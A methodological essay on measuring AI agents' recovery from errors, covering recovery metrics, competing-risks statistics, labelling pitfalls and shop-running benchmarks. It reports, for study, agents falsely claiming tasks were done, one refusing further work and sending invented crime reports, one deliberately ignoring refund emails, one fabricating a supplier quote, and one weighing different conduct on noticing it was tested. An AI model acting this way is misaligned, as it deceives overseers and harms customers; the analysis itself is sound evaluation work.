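Engineers who run servers have long tracked mean time to recovery, the average time from a breakdown to restored service. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts it to groups of cooperating language model agents. If a system goes through M episodes of fault and recovery, and episode *j* has a detected fault at time t_f(j) and coherent reasoning again at time t_r(j), then

MTTR-A = (1/M) · Σ [ t_r(j) − t_f(j) ]

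The researcher Or also recommends the median, because a few very slow recoveries, such as those that wait for a person's approval, raise the mean. Each recovery time is the sum of the times taken to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

That split doesn't fit the formula well, because the formula measures recovery time only from when the system detects the fault. The flight-search agent took five steps from onset to recovery but only three from recognition. Counted from recognition, an agent that spent 80 steps unaware of an error and then fixed it in one would look faster still. For spontaneous recovery, the count should start at the onset, and the time to recognition should be reported separately if the agent recognizes the error at all.

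Or tried the measure in 200 simulated cycles of fault and repair. A checking component declared a fault when a document search returned a poor match, or sometimes at random, and the system then chose one of four repairs with simulated delays. These were not spontaneous recoveries, and the median of 6.21 seconds reflects the delays that Or built in. The mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds. Or combines the two figures into a ratio, 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077, and reads it as about 8% of runtime spent on corrective action. The paper's own formula for uptime gives a very different answer:

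uptime = 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

The system spent nearly half its time recovering. The ratio is only a lower bound on uptime, and it is a poor one when repairs take almost as long as the gaps between faults.

For agents that often fail to recover, the larger problem is that the average includes only completed recoveries, so it would stay the same if an agent derailed fifty more times without recovering.

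### Derailments with an unknown ending

A proper recovery rate has to deal with three endings. The agent recovers, the run fails, or observation stops while the agent is still off course, which is called censoring. Take ten invented derailments and count the steps from each onset:

- five end in recovery, at steps 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8;
- two end in failure, at steps 4 and 6;
- three are still going on when observation stops, at steps 2, 5 and 9.

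The simple recovery rate is 5/10, or 50%, which assumes the agent would never have recovered from the three cut-off derailments. Dropping those three gives 5/7, or 71%, but discards evidence. In the derailment cut off at step 9, for example, the agent went nine steps without recovering. Dropping cases also favours fast recoveries, because slow ones are more likely to be cut off. The mean time to recovery is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 8)/5 = 3.2 steps, but this covers only the half of the derailments in which the agent was seen to recover.

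Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient may die of something else before the disease under study returns. They call the other death a competing event, because it rules out the event of interest. Their answer is the cumulative incidence, which *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) defines for an outcome *k* as the probability that the first event has happened by time *t* and was of type *k*:

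F_k(t) = P( T ≤ t and outcome = k )

Here *k* is recovery, failure is the competing event, and T is the number of steps from onset to whichever comes first. To estimate F, one goes through the steps in order and keeps track of U, the estimated share of derailments that have ended in neither recovery nor failure. At each step, the recovery total grows by

U × (recoveries at this step) / (derailments still under observation)

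U then shrinks by the share of derailments under observation that have just ended in recovery or failure. A cut-off does not change U and only reduces the number of derailments under observation afterwards. When a recovery and a cut-off fall on the same step, the usual convention is to count the recovery first.

| Step | Under observation | What happens | U before | Added to recovery | Total recovery |
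|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 recovery | 100% | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 recoveries, 1 cut-off | 90% | 90% × 2/9 = 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 recovery | 70% | 70% × 1/6 = 11.7% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 failure | 58.3% | 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 cut-off | 46.7% | 0 | 41.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 failure | 46.7% | 0 | 41.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 recovery | 31.1% | 31.1% × 1/2 = 15.6% | 57.2% |

The estimated chance of recovery by step 8 is 57%. The same procedure gives 27% for failure, and the remaining 16% are still unresolved.

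A simpler way to get the 57% is to give each derailment a starting weight of 10%. When one is cut off, its weight is divided equally among those still under observation. The cut-off at step 2 leaves six under observation, raising the weight of each to 11.7%. The cut-off at step 5 leaves three, raising the weight of each to 15.6%. The weights of the five recoveries are then 10 + 10 + 10 + 11.7 + 15.6, which add up to 57% after rounding.

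A common mistake is to treat failures as cut-offs too. The standard Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the chances of getting through each step without the event, then gives a recovery rate of 71%, because it redistributes the weight of failed runs to runs that can still recover, as if failed runs could recover too. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have interpreted such figures as the chance of the event in an ideal world without the competing ones. Another mistake is to count every run that has not recovered as a failure, a kind of error that *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against. In the example, 43% had not recovered by step 8, but only 27% had failed.

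The calculation assumes that derailments cut off by the end of a run would have continued like those still under observation. This is reasonable if runs stop for reasons unrelated to how the agent is doing. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how long agents hold off from claiming a resource, every run that lasts long enough stops at step 20. A fixed limit is harmless when time is measured from the start of the run, but when it is measured from the onset of an error, errors made late in a run are cut off soonest, and these may well be harder to fix. Crashes are a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure and harness problems. If agents stuck in a loop are more likely to crash the harness or time out, excluding those runs makes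 recovery look more common than it is.

Researchers also have to decide which endings count as cut-offs. If an agent declares the task finished while the error remains, that is a failure, because more steps would not have helped. Running out of steps is a failure if the limit is part of the task, as a deadline would be, but a cut-off if the researchers set the limit to save money. ReInBench labels all of these "not recovered within the observed run". That label alone is not enough to calculate a cumulative incidence, and the predictor that Duan and colleagues train on it learns to predict the end of the recording as well as the agent's failure to recover.

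A single number can summarise the speed of recovery without ignoring failures. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses the area under the survival curve up to a fixed horizon, which is the average time before the event, with longer times capped at the horizon. For recovery, the equivalent is the area above the cumulative incidence curve. This area is 5.5 for the ten derailments, which means that an average of 5.5 of the first eight steps after an error pass before the agent has recovered, if all steps after a failure count as lost. The mean time to recovery is much lower, at 3.2 steps, because it includes only the derailments from which the agent recovered.

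Ten derailments are too few for a firm estimate. Even without cut-offs, five recoveries in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. In larger datasets, the errors are not all independent, because those in the same run share a task, an agent and a history. ReInBench has almost two errors for each run that contains any, so its 1,403 errors carry less information than 1,403 independent ones would. To account for this, error bars should come from resampling whole tasks.

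### Where labels go wrong

A recovery rate will be wrong if the labels are wrong, and the easiest way to mislabel a run is to believe the agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues misleading claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstate what the agent achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different branch from the one under review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success on a set of personal-app tasks with the state of a database. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures. Labelling a run as recovered because the agent says it is back on track would count many such failures as recoveries.

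Checking the environment once is not always enough either. *Incident-Arena* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to repair a database fault, but a hidden process brings the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write succeeded in the brief window before the fault returned. Without the hidden process, the agent repaired the fault and reported correctly in all 17 runs. A recovery criterion that a single good state can satisfy is open to the same mistake. Chen and colleagues' requirement of two consecutive steps of progress offers some protection, but in long runs the repaired state should have to last longer.

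Annotators can also mark errors where there are none. If they compare a run with one reference solution, they may mark every departure from it as an error, although many tasks allow several good routes, as *DynSTEER* (2026) points out. This is worse than random noise for measuring recovery, because an agent on a legitimate detour usually reaches its goal and so seems to recover. Suppose an agent recovers from 30 of 100 real errors, and the annotators also mark 50 harmless detours as errors, all of which end well. The measured recovery rate for the same agent rises from 30% to 80/150, or 53%.

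Li and Cai tell the judge to ignore reasonable exploration that didn't work out and anything the agent could not have known at the time. Rahman and colleagues likewise judge a step on the evidence then available. Zhao and colleagues study why runs fail, so they label with hindsight and define the "decisive error" as the one that determined the eventual failure. Their labels cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate for failed runs, because an error the agent recovered from would not have been decisive.

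Judge models make mistakes too. Rahman and colleagues tested six of them on finding the first mistake in a run, and the best score was 26.8% in programming and 32.3% in computer use, with lower accuracy on longer runs. Results on simpler material are better, but they depend heavily on what the judge is given and what it has to do. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the runs of a scripted support desk. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that had left the reply unchanged. Nothing in its input could reveal those faults, and it flagged them only because it also flagged sound runs. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

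A judge with a known error rate would be manageable if the rate stayed the same. Let R be the true recovery rate, *s* the share of real recoveries that the judge accepts and *f* the share of non-recoveries that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s · R + f · (1 − R)

Suppose two agents both recover from 40% of their errors, and the judge accepts 90% of real recoveries by either. One agent writes plainly, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of its non-recoveries. The other confidently reports repairs it never made, and the judge wrongly accepts 40%. The measured recovery rates are then 42% and 60%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so researchers cannot measure them on one agent and apply them to another. It recommends checking a random sample of the judge's decisions. To compare recovery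 rates, people would need to check a separate sample for each agent. Li and Cai had their judge assess every run three times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias.

The choice of runs can affect the measured recovery rate as much as the labels do. Researchers who want to understand failure naturally collect failed runs, which contain more errors. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, 97.3% of failed runs contain at least one error, and errors make up 17.4% of the labelled segments in failed runs, against 6.3% in successful ones. But much of the recovery happens in successful runs. In ReInBench, agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of the errors in a successful run and 37.8% in an unsuccessful one. Studying only one kind of run would therefore have biased the measured rate, even with the same agents and annotators. To avoid this, researchers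 have to choose their runs before they look at how the runs ended.

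## Observing derailment in runs that last thousands of steps

Recoveries in ReInBench typically took two or three steps. A detour as long as Gemini's can only appear in a much longer run. Some of the best-documented long runs come from agents that run shops, in simulations and in a few real offices. Shops are useful for observing derailment because each task is easy, the work never ends, and money and stock provide a daily record of the agent's performance.

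### The runs of early 2025

The models in the first Vending-Bench are long out of date, but its published logs are still an unusually detailed record of how an agent goes wrong over hundreds of messages. Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, nominally five times each. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, so the same number of messages covers more days for some models than for others.

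They measure lasting competence by "days until sales stop", the number of simulated days before the agent stops selling anything. The table gives each model's average and the day on which the context reached its 30,000-token limit.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Share of the run by then | Context full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82% | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80% | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% | 57 |
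| GPT-4o | 65 | 50% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 56% | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 44% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 16% | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 13% | 32 |

A person who played the same game for five hours was still selling when they finished on day 67. Each model, on average, stopped selling well before its run ended.

If this measure records the date of the last sale, it detects only derailment that lasts until the end of the run. An agent that sells nothing for 40 days and then starts again gets the same date as one that never paused. The date also lags behind the derailment, because a stocked machine keeps selling for a while after the agent has stopped working.

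Most of the breakdowns began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its sub-agent to stock the machine. But the delivery could arrive later in the day, in which case the sub-agent reported an error. The agent then tried to solve a problem that the delivery would have resolved by evening.

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model formed a second false belief, that ten days without sales would end the business. The actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. The model searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business was closing. The $2 daily fee continued, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the model took it for theft and addressed a report of "ongoing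 automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. From then on it refused prompts to continue, first in legal notices and later in a statement of the laws of the universe.

The worst o3-mini run started from the same mistake about a delivery and also lost time looking for somebody to sort it out. By message 758 it had a sensible plan, which was to move on to the next day, but the model typed its tool calls as ordinary text until the end of the run. To recover, the Sonnet agent would have had to give up a belief about the world, while the o3-mini agent only had to change the format of its output. A count of "meltdowns" would not distinguish between the two runs.

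A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent derailed without falling idle. It checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second.

Backlund and Petersson write that agents rarely recovered from such tangents, though some did, and they give the Gemini 2.0 Flash run as the example. They don't report how many of the roughly 45 runs derailed or how many of those recovered. "Rarely" is therefore their impression from reading the logs, which deserves some weight but can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

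### Did a full context cause the breakdowns?

Language models often do worse as their input grows, so context length is an obvious possible cause of derailment. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of 0.167 between the last column of the table and the first numeric column, and concluded that growing input could not fully explain derailment.

Nine averages are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. A correlation of 0.167 across nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.56 to 0.75, which ranges from a fairly strong negative relation to a strong positive one. Removing just the Gemini 2.0 Pro row raises the correlation to 0.81. That row seems to come from one run, since the model's average and lowest net worth are the same to the cent.

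However, the higher figure would not show that full contexts cause breakdowns. Both columns count simulated days, and a model that sends few messages per day takes more days both to fill its context and to use up its 2,000 messages, so both its numbers tend to be large. Averages across models also don't show whether the trouble in any one run started when the context filled.

The order of the two dates is more informative. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context was full, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was 51 days. The input had long stopped growing by then, so growth is a poor explanation for those late stops. But the harness begins to drop the oldest text on the day the context fills, so the agents may have broken down because they lost something they needed. This test therefore can't establish the paper's suggestion that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory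 limits". That would require finding the step where each derailment began and checking which messages the model could still see.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's shopkeeper Claudius is the best-known agent to have derailed and recovered while serving real customers. Its identity episode lasted about a day in a deployment of about a month. Anthropic does not know what triggered it, but acknowledges that the setup had misled the agent in places, for instance by leading it to treat its Slack messages as email.

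Claudius made a less famous recovery in the same month, but it did not last. An employee questioned why the shop gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anyone who had stopped recording on the day of the announcement would have counted a recovery, though an aided one, since the employee had pointed out the mistake.

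In the second phase of the project, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been messaging each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents claimed a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. These conversations did not ruin the business, which became more profitable over those months. Anthropic does not say what ended each conversation. More forceful prompts eventually curbed them, but because the developers intervened, we can infer little about what the agents would have done if left alone.

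*Safety Report* (2025), from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, covers seven real vending machines in offices. In one deployment, the human staff were slow to handle refund requests. After about half an hour, the Claude Sonnet 4 agent running the machine was describing a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and creating notes and tasks with almost no practical content. Andon Labs says that in extreme cases, such escalation leads agents to stop using their tools efficiently.

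Reminders of the profit goal from staff or friendly customers helped put agents back on track. Those recoveries count as aided, while any that followed the fixed daily message in which Andon Labs' harness asks each agent to reflect on its goals count as unaided. When an agent gets both a reminder and the daily message, it is hard to tell from the log which one helped.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The café lost money for months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the company switched it to GPT-5.5. In a 2026 talk on these projects, Petersson says that the new model seems to do better, but that the comparison is messy because Gemini ran the café during the rush of publicity after the opening. Even if the improvement is real, it isn't evidence of spontaneous recovery, because the company replaced the agent that had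 been running the café.

These cases show that an agent can behave very strangely for hours and work normally afterwards, but not how often that happens. Companies write up the episodes that make good stories, and estimating the rate would require all the dull ones too, including those in which the agent quietly got worse.

### Newer models and longer simulations

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the 2025 benchmark, lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, lists the main additions as hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, which summarizes Andon Labs' description, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness trims the context at 69,000 tokens. The only headline score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates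 that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

In Petersson's talk, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87.

According to the summary of Andon Labs' page, the top models keep using tools steadily throughout the year, whereas tool use declined in the first Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' complaints have also changed. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that invented a competing quote to push a supplier's price down and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. An agent needs a good understanding of its situation to do that. So the meltdowns of 2025 have probably become rare among the best models, but the leaderboard can't confirm this, because an average of $11,182 over five runs could come from four runs that earned about $13,980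 each and a fifth that ended with nothing.

Other simulations suggest that long runs still go badly for many models. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gave 18 models five attempts each at running an online retail business for a year. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, multiplied its stake about 14 times, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs were over by day 17, before any sales revenue had come in, which left almost no time to recover. In *RetailBench* (2026), only a few of the seven models kept a supermarket going for 180 days. *MerchantBench* (2026) found a wide gap between agents and a human baseline over 48 runs of a year-long online shop.

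None of these results shows how often an agent recovered along the way.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AutoVend* because they also examined what happened during the runs. Their agents manage 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days. All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program.

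One of their cases closely resembles the situation that derailed the models of 2025. On day 170, a Kimi K3 agent tried to restock seven sites with products the warehouse did not have, while an order was still on its way. The simulator rejected all 49 requests. The agent ended the day and waited for the delivery, which is roughly what Backlund and Petersson said a human would have done.

Another case shows that recovering from an error may not prevent the agent from repeating it. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent requested four units of a product for each of four sites, but the warehouse held only three units in total. After the simulator refused the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and fixed the error in the same way. The ReInBench rules count this as two errors and two recoveries, so the agent gets a perfect score even though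 it retained nothing from the first occasion.

Shi and colleagues also found a decline that is hard to describe in terms of onset and recovery. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45, but no single step marks where the slowdown began. The agents may not have caused it, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, conditions in the simulation also changed.

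*ASIWorld*, the survival game in which most agents eventually got past explicit errors, has the most useful way of recording recovery of these benchmarks. For each kind of trouble, it records whether the agent overcame it, met it but did not overcome it, or never met it. The third category prevents an agent that never starved from being counted as having failed to recover from starvation. However, these categories don't show how many attempts a recovery took. An agent running on mimo-v2.6-pro had 468 building-site rejections before it had placed its buildings, and it gets the same mark as an agent that needed one retry. Each agent also had only one seven-hour run.

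### What a final balance leaves out

Consider three invented runs of 100 days, each starting with $500:

- Run A gains $10 a day throughout.
- Run B gains $20 a day for 30 days, does nothing for 40 days while it pays the $2 fee, and then gains $16 a day for 30 days.
- Run C gains $28 a day for 40 days and then does nothing for 60 days while it pays the fee.

All three end with $1,500. A never derailed, B derailed and recovered, and C was still off course when the run stopped.

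Net worth from real runs can be just as misleading, because an agent that refuses to work can finish with more money than agents that keep trading. The Sonnet run that ended in silence apparently finished with $476, which is the lowest figure for any Sonnet run and matches the balance the model gave in one of its own crime reports. Simulated time moves only when the agent acts, so the model paid no more fees once it stopped using its tools. GPT-4o's runs sold an average of 258 items but ended with an average of $335.

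Balances also change for reasons unrelated to coherence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored worse than its predecessors but behaved better. Petersson links the lower score to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of training meant to teach business skills. If that is right, the lower score is not evidence of how often the model derailed.

A log that could show recovery would record, for every message, the simulated date, cash, stock in storage and in the machine, orders awaiting delivery, units sold and whether each tool call worked. It needs all of these because each measure can miss something that another shows. Sales alone can't distinguish a derailment from a sensible wait for a delivery, but outstanding orders can. Counting tool calls would have revealed the o3-mini agent's derailment but not the Haiku agent's, because the Haiku agent kept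 making threats every day. The log also needs message numbers alongside the dates because the Sonnet agent kept producing messages after its simulated date stopped advancing.

With these series, an analyst could flag every stretch of, say, seven simulated days or 100 messages in which the agent had money or stock but took no step that could lead to a sale. Someone would then read each flagged stretch to check whether an error had caused it. In the invented runs, B would give a recovery after 40 days and C a derailment cut off at 60 days, and the analyst could include both directly in a cumulative incidence curve.

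Derailment may also occur in successful runs. In its most profitable run, o3-mini had periods when it only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. If errors caused those periods, the run contains several recoveries that nobody has labelled.

Agents sometimes neglect tasks deliberately. In one run of the competitive version of the benchmark, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a time series, this choice looks as if the agent has lost track of its inbox.

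Other errors don't show up in the figures. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 concluded that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

### No derailment in five runs

Suppose that a model gets through five runs of Vending-Bench 2 without derailing. If each run derails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

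p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of five runs derails, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the derailment rate is 45%. A model that derails in 45% of runs would still produce five clean runs about one time in twenty. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 52%.

| Runs, none with a derailment | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

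Counting messages instead of runs does not solve the problem. Five clean runs of 6,000 messages make 30,000 messages, so by the same reasoning the limit is about one derailment per 10,000 messages, or 45% again over 6,000 messages. Counting messages does give a limit for shorter jobs, such as 18% for a 2,000-message job, but only if the risk per message stays constant, which is doubtful for agents whose mistakes depend on their history.

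Estimating a recovery rate takes far more data, because only the runs that derail contribute to it. If one run in ten derails, it takes about 300 runs to collect 30 derailments. At 60 to 100 million tokens a run, that is 18 to 30 billion tokens for one model. If the agent recovered from half of the 30, the estimate would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

Pooling runs helps less than it seems to. The 90 runs in *E-Commerce Bench* come from 18 models, so an average over all of them doesn't describe any particular model. The 15 runs in *AutoVend* all used one simulated world and the same random seed. They show how much the agents vary in that world, but agents might run into different problems in another.

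The shortage of runs is most severe in real deployments, since each one happens only once. Petersson addresses this by copying a live agent's history and surroundings at a chosen moment and running many simulated continuations from there. The real history also makes the agent less likely to notice that it is in a test. In ordinary Vending-Bench runs, noticing this can change an agent's behaviour. One model considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be hurt.

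Andon Labs tried the method on an incident at a radio station where Gemini had played a song closely associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. The two models that never played it could still have a true rate of up to 11%. The replays also don't measure how often a station gets such a request, which only the original deployment can show.

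## Restarting agents from a saved mistake

In its replays, Andon Labs put four models in the same situation and compared what each did next. Researchers can do the same with a mistake by saving the environment and the history just after an agent goes wrong, then letting other agents continue from that point.

### Giving every model the same mistake

Recovery rates from natural runs are hard to compare because each model makes its own mistakes. A model's rate R(m) is an average over them:

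R(m) = Σ w(m, e) · ρ(m, e)

Here w(m, e) is the share of model *m*'s errors that are of kind *e*, and ρ(m, e) is its chance of recovering from an error of that kind. Suppose two models recover from 60% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. The weaker model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and recovers from 50 of the 100. The stronger model makes 10 easy errors and 40 hard ones, and recovers from 10 of the 50. Their overall recovery rates are 50% and 20%, although they are equally good at recovering from each kind of error.

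Something similar happens with real agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted computer-use agents from their own failures. GPT 5.5 had only 27 failed runs, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 167. They also note that the faults left in GPT 5.5's runs were harder than those in Claude Opus 4.8's.

A shared set of saved states makes w the same for every model, so any difference in R comes from ρ. To rebuild a state, the harness starts from the task's original snapshot and replays the recorded actions. With T again giving the state that follows an action,

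s(t+1) = T( s(t), a(t) )

A replay reproduces the recording only if nothing else changes the state. For the desktop benchmark GUI-RobustEval, Bu, Liu and colleagues (*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, 2026) therefore switched off automatic updates and notifications, and human annotators confirmed that each replay matched. Experts also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that the history before the chosen error was clean.

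Takeover depth is the number of steps between the error and the point where an agent takes over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks from depth 0 and 33.5% from depth 5. Bu and colleagues suggest that the environment drifts further from the goal with each step and that the extra history misleads the agent.

When models restart from the same saved mistakes, their recovery rates show which model recovers more often from those mistakes. A model may seldom make those mistakes in its own runs, so the rate doesn't show how often it will recover there.

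### Own, inherited and injected errors

Restarting an agent from its own error is the closest match to spontaneous recovery, because whatever caused the error is still there. If the model misread a screen, for example, it may misread it the same way when it looks again. But each model then starts from different errors, which makes models harder to compare.

Inherited errors come from another model's run. They are just as natural, and every model can start from them. Strictly, recovery from an inherited error isn't spontaneous, because the agent that recovers didn't make the error. The test can stand in for spontaneous recovery only if models treat other models' mistakes much as they treat their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Models corrected errors less often in their own output than when the same kind of error came from outside. In one set of mathematics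 problems, models produced 179.5% more correction markers (words such as "But" and "However") when the errors came from outside. Those tests used single answers, not agent runs. The difference may also be smaller when the harness presents the inherited history as the model's own earlier turns.

Injected faults are problems that researchers create on purpose, so they can control what goes wrong, when it happens and whether the agent can still complete the task. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, includes some tool failures that clear on a retry, some that require a different tool and some that leave no workable route, so giving up is sometimes the right answer. Researchers can't use injected faults to measure how often such problems arise in ordinary work.

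Injected and hand-picked errors may also differ from the ones agents make on their own. Bu and colleagues compared failed runs by 12 agents with existing training data and found that the data consisted mostly of simple slips that show at once. The agents' own errors more often involved perception and planning, and some became visible only several steps later. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that the same error text could lead to different actions depending on where in the conversation it appeared. A benchmark that inserts an error message in an unusual place may therefore measure the effect of the placement.

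Some benchmarks mix the sources. In *ParaRecover* (2026), errors from real runs keep the test realistic, and injected ones add variety and difficulty.

### Faults that announce themselves

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with very obvious faults. The agent has to answer questions about databases and can search through 4,450 functions to do it. Each of the 830 questions has at least two solutions that use different functions. When the agent tries one solution, the benchmark disables the function but leaves another solution working, and returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

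An agent that adapted perfectly would score the same with and without the faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Three open-weight models lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy.

A good part of the loss seems to come from searching, so the agents did not necessarily ignore the message. They had to find a replacement among thousands of functions, and in 53% to 66% of the failures the right function never appeared in their search results. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the three functions it needed, the fault reduced its accuracy only slightly. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

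A fall in the average also mixes tasks the agent could have done without the fault with tasks it would have failed anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running every trial twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. Let C be 1 if the trial without the fault succeeds and F be 1 if the trial with it succeeds. Their conditional recovery rate is

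Σ C·F / Σ C

In the main study, the fault is a lost acknowledgement, which leaves the agent unable to tell whether an action, such as a payment, went through. Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 trials without the fault, or 83.5%. With the fault, they succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, or 46.7%.

Newer commercial models did no better. Under a simple retry rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of trials that had no fault but recovered in only 21% of trials in which the acknowledgement went missing. It left duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 66% of trials.

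These figures depend heavily on things outside the model. For the two commercial models together, simple retries recovered from 78% of faults that occurred before the remote system had changed anything, but from only 21% of faults that occurred just afterwards. When Sah and colleagues made every server recognise and ignore repeated requests, recovery rose to 97%. An agent with a 21% recovery rate may therefore need better tools more than better judgement. The test set also has only 12 workflows, and running each one many times does not show that the results hold for other workflows.

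In both benchmarks, the agent is told that something has gone wrong, which is a worse limitation for measuring spontaneous recovery. Gemini received no such warning that its belief about the vending-machine delivery was false.

### Inheriting a failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which models inherit another model's errors. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, gave GPT-4o mini tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, and kept the runs that failed. Stronger models then tried to finish the same tasks from the environment and history that GPT-4o mini had left. They took over at the end of the failed run, so they could inherit several errors rather than only the first.

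The five stronger models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving fresh tasks.

The change in ranking supports that conclusion, though with five models and success rates this low, a few tasks could alter the order. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because keeping only failed runs also keeps the harder tasks. Suppose GPT-4o mini had solved one task in ten and the stronger models always solved those tasks as well. Their clean-start average on the remaining tasks would be

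(26.3 − 10) / 90 = 18%

The inherited mess would then account for only the fall from 18% to 11%, rather than the whole fall from 26%. Letta compares the Recovery-Bench scores with scores on the original benchmark but does not say that the two cover the same tasks.

Some failed tasks may have been faulty. Terminal-Bench (2026) later fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Recovery-Bench predates that version, but a task that nobody can complete always ends up in a collection of failed runs. Such a collection also leaves out the recoveries in successful runs. Of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 71% contained at least one recovery.

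Letta's comparison of three starting conditions is more informative because it varies what the new agent receives. In the first, the agent started in the environment the failed run had left behind, with no account of the earlier attempt. This alone reduced success considerably. Adding a summary of the earlier actions reduced it further, and adding the full action history gave the worst results. Letta attributes the drop to "context pollution", leftovers of failed work in the environment or the context that mislead the agent. If the history does harm, clearing it might help, which is the argument for a reset.

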